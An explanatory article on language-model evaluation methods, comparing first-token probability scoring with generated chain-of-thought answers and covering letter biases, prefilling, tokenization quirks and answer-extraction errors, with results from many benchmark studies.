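# First-Token Scoring and Chain-of-Thought Generation as Measures of What a Language Model Can Do

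## What first-token scoring and generated answers each measure

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. By repeating that step, it can write answers, essays or code. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and many benchmarks are multiple-choice. Two common ways to get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question are to look up which answer letter has the highest probability of coming next, or to let the model write, often with some reasoning before the answer, and grade the letter it ends on.

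The two methods can give quite different scores for the same model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested four small chat models on MMLU, a widely used exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by letter probabilities, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 50.8% when the researchers graded its written replies. Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored about the same both ways (53.2% and 53.6%). A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or it may result largely from how the tester extracted the answer.

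### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the network over its input is a forward pass. It yields a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more likely next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024), where $x$ is the text so far, $V$ the vocabulary and $L(y;x)$ the logit of token $y$:

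$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y;x))}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z;x))}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, and raising one token's logit by 1 makes that token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs another forward pass. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can differ.

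Research on this subject involves three kinds of model. A base model has been through only the first and largest stage of training, in which it is trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Given an exam question, it may continue with the answer or with another exam question, since both are plausible text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and give helpful replies. A reasoning model has been trained to write out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Some let the user turn off this written reasoning.

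### One question, two methods

Here is an invented question in the usual format:

```
A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 16:10.
How long is the journey?
A. 85 minutes
B. 95 minutes
C. 105 minutes
D. 155 minutes
Answer:
```

First-token scoring runs one forward pass over this prompt and looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. Suppose A has probability 0.30, B 0.24, C 0.12 and D 0.04, while all other tokens, such as "The" or "To", share the remaining 0.30. A is the most probable of the four labels, so the tester records "85 minutes", which is wrong.

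Now the tester replaces the last line with a request to work the problem out. The model generates: "From 14:35 to 15:35 is 60 minutes, and from 15:35 to 16:10 is another 35, so the journey takes 95 minutes. Answer: B." A short program finds the B at the end, a step called answer extraction, and the tester records a correct answer.

The B in the second run also came out of a softmax after a forward pass. What differs is the input to that pass, which by then included the words "95 minutes". First-token scoring depends on $P(a \mid x)$, the probability of label $a$ straight after the prompt $x$. With a chain of thought $r$ in between, the chance of ending on $a$ is

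$$\sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

which averages over all the reasoning the model might write. Nothing forces the two quantities to favour the same label. The written steps also give the model many more forward passes, and so more computation, before it commits to a letter. They can lead it astray as well, and extraction can fail on an answer that was right.

### The scoring rules

The first-token rule goes back at least to MMLU itself. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, ended every prompt with "Answer:", after up to five solved examples, and took as the prediction whichever of the four letters had the highest probability:

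$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(a \mid x)$$

The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% under this rule, while the three smaller ones stayed near 25%.

One variant divides each of the four probabilities by their total so that they sum to one. In the train example the total is 0.70, so A rises from 0.30 to 0.43 and B from 0.24 to 0.34. The top answer and the accuracy stay the same, but the rescaled figures no longer show that 30% of the probability was on tokens that are not answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both the original and rescaled probabilities as measures of confidence and notes that neither gives the probability of the final answer that a chain-of-thought model writes.

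A different family of rules ignores the letters and scores the full text of each option. If option $a_i$ consists of tokens $a_i^1, a_i^2, \ldots$, its log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

Every extra token adds a negative number to this sum, which favours short options. For example, a two-token option with log-probabilities of −2 and −1 sums to −3, so it beats a five-token option at −0.8 per token, which sums to −4. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.5 and −0.8, so the longer option wins. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes this correction and two others. One divides by bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer. The other subtracts the option's log-likelihood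 without the question, to correct for phrases that are common in English. Single-letter labels need no length correction, provided each letter is one token.

Full-text scoring often leaves the other options out of the prompt, a set-up known as cloze scoring. This suits some questions poorly, because the right answer depends on the other options. In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) gives the example of a question that asks which item has the greatest mass, where "puppy" is right if the alternative is a chicken but wrong if it is a horse. He used GPT-4o to count such questions in ARC Challenge, a school science benchmark, and got 31%. When he put all the options in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 64% to 93%. Both scores were based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answers, without any generated reasoning.

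Scoring by letter is not always better than cloze scoring. When Biderman and colleagues made a similar switch on the same benchmark, from cloze scoring to an MMLU-style prompt, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 56.7% to 81.3%, but the older GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, about the score expected from guessing. Scoring by letter requires a model to connect an option's content to its label, and weak models may fail to do that even when they can handle the content. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern by model size. Cloze scoring was more informative for models with 2 billion parameters, and lettered options became competitive for larger ones. In one of the paper's comparisons, two defensible set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite order.

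### Why probability scoring lasted, and what it needs

Probability scoring suited the models of 2020. GPT-3 and its contemporaries followed instructions poorly, and Wang and colleagues point out that these models' free text was often impossible to interpret as a choice. Reading probabilities forces a choice among the options. This also works for partly trained models, which is a large part of why the method is still used in 2026. A developer deciding which dataset to train on wants to compare small models early in training, before they can write useful answers. Qian and colleagues add that the probability of the right answer can climb steadily during training while accuracy stays flat, because accuracy rises only when the right option overtakes the others.

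First-token scoring is also convenient. It involves no sampling, so repeated runs agree (apart from small numerical differences between machines), and no answer has to be extracted from a paragraph. The letter version also takes very little compute. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) reports that cloze scoring takes one forward pass per option, or two per option with the correction for common phrases. Scoring letters takes one pass for the whole question, while a 500-token chain of thought takes about 500.

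First-token scoring requires access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute them, but companies that sell access through an interface decide what to return. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, returned log-probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that among the leading closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned the 20 most probable tokens at each position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini stopped returning log-probabilities with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never offered them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which depends on first-token probabilities, lists GPT-6 Astra among the models that had to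 be left out because the necessary log-probabilities weren't available. A list of five tokens can also be too short, since on a question with ten options it will omit at least five labels, and more if "The" or "Sure" takes a place.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open models by the likelihood of each option and closed models by their generated text, so a gap between an open and a closed model in its results may be partly due to the difference in method.

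### How the answer is read, and whether reasoning comes first

Testers make two separate choices that people often treat as a single choice between "log-probs" and "chain of thought". The first is the readout, which is whether the tester takes the answer from token probabilities or from generated text. The second is whether the model writes any reasoning before it answers. An answer without reasoning is a direct answer, whichever readout the tester uses. Either readout can be used with or without reasoning, which gives four set-ups. The accuracies in the table are invented, for one imaginary model on one benchmark.

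| Readout | Direct answer | Chain of thought first |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | First-token scoring: take the most probable label straight after the prompt. **52%** | Let the model reason, append "Answer:", then take the most probable label. **79%** |
| Generated text | Let the model reply at once, then extract the label from the reply. **60%** | Let the model reason and conclude, then extract the label from the conclusion. **78%** |

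The method in the top right cell is the least familiar. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) use it in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*. They feed a reasoning model's own output back to it with "Answer:" at the end, and can then read the label probabilities as they would for any other model.

A comparison of first-token scoring with a full chain of thought moves diagonally across the table, from 52% to 78%. Both choices change at once, and the gap of 26 points has two parts:

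$$78 - 52 = \underbrace{(60 - 52)}_{\text{readout: } 8} + \underbrace{(78 - 60)}_{\text{reasoning: } 18}$$

Crediting all 26 points to reasoning would overstate its effect by 8. But the split depends on the route. If we go through the top right cell, reasoning adds 27 points and the change of readout subtracts one. The two splits differ because, in the invented example, the first token is a poor guide to the answer only when the model has not yet reasoned. Neither route is the correct one, so a report of the split should give the route or, better, all four scores.

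The figures from *Look at the Text* apply only to the left-hand column, because the researchers told the models to reply with a single letter. The readout part was 20.6 points for Gemma, 8.2 and 7.4 for two Llama 2 models, and 0.4 for Mistral. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that on more than half of the MMLU questions, the smaller of those Llama models wrote a different answer from the one its first token indicated. The text scores in *Look at the Text* may reflect a little reasoning, since one of the replies it prints works out a least common multiple before naming the letter, despite the instruction.

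Evaluations tend to change both how the answer is read and whether the model can reason first. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical knowledge in over 100 languages, scores base models by the log-probability of each solution and instruction-tuned models by generated text of up to 2,048 tokens. Each method is sensible for its kind of model. But if an instruction-tuned model beats its base model on such a test, the difference combines the effects of the extra training, the scoring method and any reasoning the tuned model wrote.

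### Latent, unreachable and absent

When a model fails a question, it has failed under one set-up, and it helps to have separate terms for the possible causes.

A latent capability is an ability or piece of knowledge that one test misses and another procedure brings out without teaching it. The model's ability to answer the train question is an example, because first-token scoring missed it and asking the model to show its working brought it out. If a researcher first trains the model on a thousand timetable problems and it then succeeds, the ability may be new rather than latent.

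An answer is unreachable if a stated elicitation method did not produce it within a stated budget. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance, such as better prompts, many samples or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). The budget is the amount the method uses of resources such as samples, tokens per answer or training examples. A claim that an answer is unreachable is a finding only if it names both the method and the budget. If a model gets an open-ended question right in one sample out of a hundred, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent samples is $1 - 0.99^k$, which is about 10% for ten samples and 63% for a hundred. A tester would therefore probably call the answer unreachable after ten samples but not after a hundred. This measure doesn't work for a four-option question, because blind guessing picks the right letter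 at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

A length limit also caps how much a model can reason. Jo and colleagues stopped their reasoning models at 4,096 tokens, which cut off between 2.8% and 6.8% of the outputs before the reasoning had finished. Most of those outputs had become repetitive, so a higher limit might not have helped many of them, but readers couldn't tell that from the score alone.

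Knowledge is absent when the model does not hold it, and so does no better than a comparable model never trained on the information. Failure under one method, or several, does not establish this. For example, a model might get the founding year of a small brewery wrong by first-token scoring and again in a hundred sampled chains of thought. This shows that the year is unreachable by those methods at that budget. Testers could then fine-tune the model on questions about other breweries, and do the same with a twin model trained on the same text minus every page about this brewery. If the original then gives the right year more often than the twin, the knowledge was latent. If the twin does just as well, the right answers came from guessing or from general knowledge about breweries, and the results are not evidence of a stored fact. For a large model, the twin would cost about as much to train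 as the original, so testers usually have to use weaker comparisons.

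## When the first token is not the model's answer

First-token scoring assumes that the model is about to name an option. With chat models that is often false. Suppose a tester asks an instruction-tuned model a four-option question whose right answer is B, and these are the probabilities for the first token of its reply:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 |
| "The" | 0.20 |
| A | 0.01 |
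| B | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 |
| D | 0.02 |

The four letters together have a first-token probability of only 0.10. C has half of that, so first-token scoring records C, and a tester who rescales the four figures to sum to 1 will report it with 50% confidence. But nine replies in ten begin with a word, as in "Sure! The answer is B." If 80% of those replies choose B, and every reply that opens with a letter gives that letter as its answer, then adding the 0.02 probability of opening with B makes the model's answer B with probability $0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.74$. The 0.05 for C is only the probability that a reply opens with C. The model needed no reasoning to get this question right, but the tester marked it wrong because first-token scoring ignores the answers in replies that begin with a word.

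The first token can also be a valid option letter without being the model's answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". The first token matches the label "A", but here it is the English article.

### How often the two answers differ

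In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues measured this problem by comparing each model's first-token choice with its written reply to the same question. They tested six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a set of American opinion-survey questions from which they kept 414 about public issues. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, and used a trained classifier to identify the choice in each written reply.

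They also tried four versions of the instruction. The loosest told the model to select one option. A stricter one asked for only a single letter, and another told the model to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth showed a blank template that ended in "Answer: C".

On OpinionQA, the two readouts disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases. That figure belongs to Llama 2 7B, and the rate fell to 13.3% for the 70B version. Stricter wording reduced the disagreement for most models but did not remove it. On MMLU, with the request for a single letter, the results were:

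| Model | Readouts disagree | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The gaps in accuracy are much smaller than the rates of disagreement. Mistral 7B v0.2 gave two different answers to about one question in ten, yet its two scores are only 0.4 points apart because the disagreements nearly cancelled out. Similar scores don't show that the two readouts agree on individual questions. The size of a gap is also a little uncertain. *Look at the Text*, the follow-up paper, reports the same first-token score for Llama 2 7B but 43.1% for its text answers, so about two points of that gap probably depend on how the text answers were evaluated.

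When the template in the prompt read "Answer: C", first-token scoring chose C for about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers, compared with 32.1% when the instruction was to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. Changing the template to "Answer: A/B/C" moved both the first-token and the written answers towards A and B. An example meant to show only the format can thus give the model an answer to copy. Solved examples with real answers carry a milder version of this risk. *ABCD* (2026) reports that the mix of correct letters among them can affect a model's score.

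First-token scoring and the model's written answer can also differ when the model refuses a question. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the OpinionQA questions, but first-token scoring always returns one of the listed options, even when the model goes on to write that it can't answer. On MMLU, the same model refused all 895 questions in the "moral scenarios" subject, so it got none of them right in text, but first-token scoring still gave it a score.

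Which score to use depends on the purpose. The zero accurately describes what a user would get, but it doesn't show whether the model can judge the scenarios, since the model might refuse whether or not it could answer correctly. The forced letters might be informative if they are more accurate than guessing, but they come from a position where the model would otherwise have started an apology.

### Whether the written answer is steadier

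In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues tested which readout changes less when a question is altered in ways that shouldn't matter. They added typos, swapped letters or words, reordered the options, and added three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know"). For all but the last change, they measured consistency by entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if its answers split evenly between two options.

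Reordering had the largest effect. Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.04 for first-token choices and 0.68 for text answers, and Gemma 7B's was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B, whose first token usually matches its text answer, both were 0.52. The added options changed the first-token choice on nearly 70% of questions in the worst case, and changed the text answer much less often. Mistral was again the exception, at about 25% for both.

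Text answers are steadier partly because of refusals, since a model that refuses every time is perfectly consistent. On "moral scenarios", Llama 2 7B's text output shows no preference for any letter only because the model never picks one. Refusals can't fully explain the difference, though, because Gemma rarely answered outside the options and its text answers were still steadier than its first-token answers.

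Llama 2's replies always began with a space token, and Gemma's usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the results slightly more robust, but taking the answer from the generated text still worked better.

### One letter, two tokens

Even when the model is about to name a letter, the tester can look up the wrong token for that letter. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" and "D" with a space in front are different tokens. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the natural continuation is the version with the space. Some testers put the space in the prompt instead and then look up the bare letter.

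*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. On MMLU, all 15 scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, though two of the gains were not statistically significant. Qwen 3 8B rose from 72.8% to 74.6%. The largest gain was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on a sentence-completion benchmark. The choice also changed which model ranked first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct beat Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but lost by 82.6% to 83.2% with the space in the token.

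First-token scoring cannot distinguish between options that share a first token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a coherence-rating prompt. Adding a space before each of the five ratings raised their combined first-token probability on Qwen3-4B from almost nothing to 99%. But the tokenizer made the space a separate token, so all five ratings got the same score.

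### Fixing the start of the reply

If a model opens its replies with "Sure" instead of an answer letter, the tester can use prefilling. The tester begins the model's reply with words such as "The correct option is:" and reads the letter probabilities that follow. The model continues from those words as if it had written them.

One reason to think this is fairly harmless is that a reply's opening word may have little to do with whether the reply is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on school maths problems. When the researchers forced other openings, the model solved nearly as many problems. But it could still work through each problem after the opening, which a prefilled multiple-choice answer doesn't allow.

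Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling on eight models and 14 benchmarks. On MMLU, it raised the share of questions where Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was a valid label from 9.5% to 99.3%, and the model's accuracy by first-token scoring from 63.1% to 68.4%. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose far more, from 33.9% to 72.1%. Average gains across the benchmarks ranged from 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model. Prompting the model to answer with only a letter was less reliable. It raised Gemma 2 9B's MMLU accuracy to 70.2% but lowered Ministral 8B's from 62.1% to 57.0%.

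Prefilling can also fail. Even with it, Phi-4's top token was a valid label on only 41.2% of MMLU questions, and it lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions from 77.5% to 64.3%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that when models had to pick a number, a prefilled Mistral 7B gave valid answers a combined probability below 0.0001. Testers therefore have to check that prefilling works for their model and prompt.

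A tester can easily check for this problem by adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens before rescaling. In the example at the start of this section the total is 0.10, which should make the tester suspicious. Guo and colleagues found a more extreme case with Qwen3 models. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, and permitted only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The models tended to answer the quoted question first. On Qwen3-4B the median combined probability of the five numbers was about $10^{-15}$, yet rescaling still produced ordinary-looking forecasts.

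Averaged over three Qwen3 models, those forecasts scored 0.49 at separating questions the reader got right from those it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prefilling "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the score to 0.62, which is still weak.

The scores can still be useful when the total is low. Llama 3.1 8B got its 63.1% on MMLU from letters that were seldom its most probable token. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. The tokens "True" and "False" had almost no probability, but after rescaling they separated right answers from wrong ones well, at 0.86 on the same scale. A low total is a warning, and to find out whether it matters, the tester has to compare the scores with known answers or at least read what the model writes.

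### Preferences for letters and positions

Prefilling gets the model to name a letter, but the model may favour some letters regardless of the options' content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured this effect by moving every right answer to the same position. LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the original order, 68.2% with all the right answers at A, and 41.2% with all of them at D. On a sample where each letter was right equally often, the model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

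In an ordinary prompt, A is also the first option and D the last, so the preference could be for the letter or for the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They grouped questions by correct letter, measured the model's accuracy on each group, and took the standard deviation, which should be close to zero for a model with no preference. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with normal labels and 5.1 when the labels were shuffled so that any letter could appear in any position. It dropped to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, so the letters were the main cause for this model. Several other models still clearly preferred certain positions without labels.

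The simplest repair is to ask each question once for every rotation of its options and average the probabilities that each option receives. Over four rotations, every option appears once under each letter, so a constant preference for A helps them all equally. This takes four forward passes per question. Zheng and colleagues' cheaper method, PriDe, uses rotations on about 5% of the questions to estimate how much the model favours each letter, and divides that estimate out of the rest. It assumes that

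$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{option under that letter})$$

Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 on a question, and its general preferences for those letters are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Dividing each probability by the preference for that letter gives 1.00, 1.75, 0.75 and 0.50, so the answer changes from A to B.

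These repairs don't all correct the same thing. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, including Qwen3 models and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On questions with at least three options, moving all the right answers from the best letter to the worst lowered accuracy by 16.7 points on average. PriDe cut this drop to 9.6 points, but the answers to just as many questions still changed with the order of the options. Another repair multiplies the probabilities an option receives in each order and its reverse. This cut the drop to 8.2 points and also reduced the number of questions whose answers changed by about a third.

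More stable answers were often still wrong. With the reversed orders, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions on which the model kept choosing the same wrong option rose by 6.2 points. Ok and colleagues also found that answers changed mostly on questions where the two leading options were close in probability, and that more accurate models changed their answers much less. Some sensitivity to order therefore probably reflects real uncertainty, which we should not expect any readout to remove.

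The order of the answer options can affect whether a model answers at all. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the model switched between an answer and "unknown" on 7.8% of the questions in a social-bias test when only the order of the options changed.

Shuffling the options can't help if their wording reveals the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) had models answer legal questions from the options alone, and changing the position of the right answer made little difference to how well they did.

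Scoring the full text of each option removes the letters and any preference for them, but it lowered accuracy for most models Zheng and colleagues tested. It also doesn't solve the "Sure" problem, since it still measures how likely the option's text is straight after the prompt. To neutralise the labels, *ABCD* proposes keeping the options in the prompt, giving them all the same label, and having the model write out its choice in full. Software then matches the reply to the option closest in meaning. *ABCD* reports more stable results than with standard scoring, but this method requires generating text, so it loses much of the convenience of reading one token.

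### What the repairs leave untested

The main results here on newer models come from models with public weights, and *Mind the Gap*, Guo and colleagues, and Ok and colleagues tested models with at most 72 billion parameters. The results show that missing letters, variant tokens and order effects persisted in models newer than Llama 2, but they can't show how common these problems are in the leading closed models of 2026, most of which don't return the probabilities needed to check.

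When these repairs work, they measure the model's direct answer more accurately. Prefilling makes the model answer with the next token, and rotating the options four times gives four separate direct answers, none of which can build on another. Neither lets the model reason before answering, which can raise its score. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% on MMLU when it answered directly, using the better token for each letter, and 70.1% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

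## How answers are extracted from generated reasoning and scored

A model that reasons before it answers may write thousands of tokens, and the tester needs software to find the answer among them. The score can depend heavily on the rule that software uses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three extraction rules on the same saved responses from Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.4%. Taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.9%, and a looser search for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

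### From generated text to a mark

The train question can also be asked without options, in which case the right answer is 95 minutes. The software generates tokens until the model produces a special token that ends its reply, a stop string appears, or the reply reaches a token limit. A badly chosen stop string or a low limit cuts the reasoning short. For example, stopping at the first blank line works for one-line answers but ends most chains of thought after a paragraph.

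The extraction program then looks for the answer and might return "1 hour 35 min". Normalisation converts this to a standard form, here "95", which is compared with the reference answer and marked. An error at any of these steps can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

*PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change state, gives its extraction and scoring rules in full. The prompt asks for a last line with "Final Answer:" followed by true, false or a whole number. If the marker is missing, the program takes the last true/false value or whole number in the text. A response with no usable answer counts as wrong, and a response cut off at the token limit earns credit only if the program finds a correct answer in the text generated before the cutoff. The fallback recovers answers when a model omits the marker, but in a cut-off response the last number may be an intermediate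 result.

Normalisation can fail even when the program has extracted the right words. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, at first marked "the entire limb" wrong because the answer key had an underscore between "entire" and "limb". It also rejected a range written with an en dash because the key used a hyphen. The benchmark's maintainers changed nine items to multiple choice. The number of cases in which a model got one of these items wrong both with and without the relevant policy text then fell from 107 to 16. *AusClinBench* acknowledges that some of the improvement may have come from the list of options making the questions easier.

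A normalisation error can also look like an experimental result. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint lowers accuracy. In one run, the scoring program marked 154 of 400 responses correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. But the prompt had asked for a source marker, and the program treated that marker as part of the answer. With the marker removed, the program marked all 800 responses correct. The hint had only changed how often the model added the marker.

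### Ways to find the answer

Pattern matching is the method that needs the least computation. It usually relies on regular expressions, which are formal descriptions of strings such as "the answer is" followed by a number. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries four patterns on GSM8K in a fixed order: a number after "####", a number in a LaTeX box, a number after "the answer is", and the last number in the text. The program extracted no number from fewer than 0.1% of responses. Because the last pattern matches almost any response to a maths problem, this low rate is evidence only that the program nearly always returned a number.

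Stricter patterns fail more often, and how often they fail varies by model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. Its patterns found no answer 1.3% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, 14.5% for Gemma 3 1B and 47.4% for the 3B Llama 3 model. A leaderboard that used these patterns would rank models partly by how well they follow a format.

Jo and colleagues compared five extraction rules on reasoning models. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with a rule that matched a strict phrase, 68.4% with a longer list of phrases, and 72.1% with a further rule written for that benchmark. On the original MMLU, Qwen3-8B scored higher than both the 14B and 32B versions when the strict phrase was used. Pattern matching can also misread answers to questions that ask which statement is *not* correct, because the model may write "B is correct" while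 ruling B out.

A second method is to train a classifier to read the reply and pick an option. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies to OpinionQA questions by hand and compared several extractors on a held-out part of them:

| Extractor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, four examples in the prompt | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
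| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

Eighty labelled replies were enough for most of the gain. The test replies came from the same five chat models and the same survey as the training replies, so we can't assume that the classifier would be 99% accurate on a new model's long chains of thought.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested extractors on longer replies in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions, and had four people label the intended answer in 1,000 of the replies. The extractors were a set of regular expressions and two versions of xFinder, a language model fine-tuned to extract answers. The table gives each method's agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 when the labels are identical.

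| Method | Free reply | Chain of thought | Fixed answer format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8B | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5B | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| First-token scoring | 74.7 | n/a | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Agreement among the people | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The choice of extractor hardly matters when the format is fixed. All the extractors did worst on chains of thought, but people still agreed with each other on those replies, so most of them contained an answer a reader could identify.

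Testers can also ask a general-purpose model to extract the answer, without training it for the job. *LogicSkills* (2026) did this for logic problems and estimated that the extractor was right 98–99% of the time. GPT-4o reviewed 100 extractions and flagged five. A person then checked those five and ten of the others, and found one doubtful case and one clear error, in which the model had revised its answer partway through and the extractor had missed the change. No person read the remaining 85, so the estimate relies heavily on GPT-4o's review.

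An extractor that can answer the test questions may do so instead of extracting the tested model's answers. Molfese and colleagues gave the extractor xFinder replies that didn't settle on any option, for which it should have returned "no valid answer". With one type of these replies, the 8B version named an option 58.9% of the time on MMLU-Redux, and 68.2% of those options were correct. Random choices would have been correct about 25% of the time, so the extractor was probably solving some of the questions itself and raising the tested model's score. With another type, the 0.5B version named an option 96.9% of the time, but only 23.1% of those options were correct, which looks more like guessing.

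The last method is a second prompt, in which the tester gives the model its own reasoning back, adds "Answer:", and has it state only the answer. Jo and colleagues found that this beat the best extraction rule for all five of their models on MMLU. Qwen3-32B rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, which put it ahead of the 14B model, as its size would suggest. The other models gained between 1.2 and 4.0 points. When the researchers labelled 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed, the second prompt matched their labels much more often than the rules did. On GSM8K, however, Qwen3-8B scored 91.1% with the second prompt and 91.9% with a tuned list of phrases.

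The second prompt could also give the model another chance to solve the problem. Jo and colleagues' results with different models in the second step suggest that this effect is usually small. When the tiny Qwen3-0.6B read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and stated the answer, the score was 86.3%, so nearly all the answers must have been recoverable from the text. But when Qwen3-8B finished the reasoning of a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the score was 72.5%, compared with 68.8% when the weaker model finished its own. It is therefore safer to use the tested model for both steps.

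### Replies without a clear answer

Some replies stop before they reach an answer. Jo and colleagues report how the best extraction rule for each model handled replies cut off at 4,096 tokens. For Qwen3-32B, a phrase rule scored 37.1% of these replies as right and 32.2% as wrong, and found no answer in 30.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the best rule took the last single capital letter and found no answer in only 4.4%. That rule accepts a letter from the middle of a discussion, so it can record a choice the model hadn't made. A second prompt can also get an answer from unfinished reasoning, but this measures what the model answers when interrupted. The tester has to raise the token limit to find out what it would have answered with more room.

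In other replies, the reasoning contradicts the final answer. Molfese and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked where archaeologists have found most Venus figurines. The model correctly reasons that the continent is Europe, which is option A, but then writes "Answer: B. Africa". A pattern matcher records B and marks it wrong. The human labellers were told to record such replies as having no valid answer, which also earns no credit. If the reasoning supports a wrong option but the final letter happens to be right, the pattern matcher gives credit and the labellers' policy does not.

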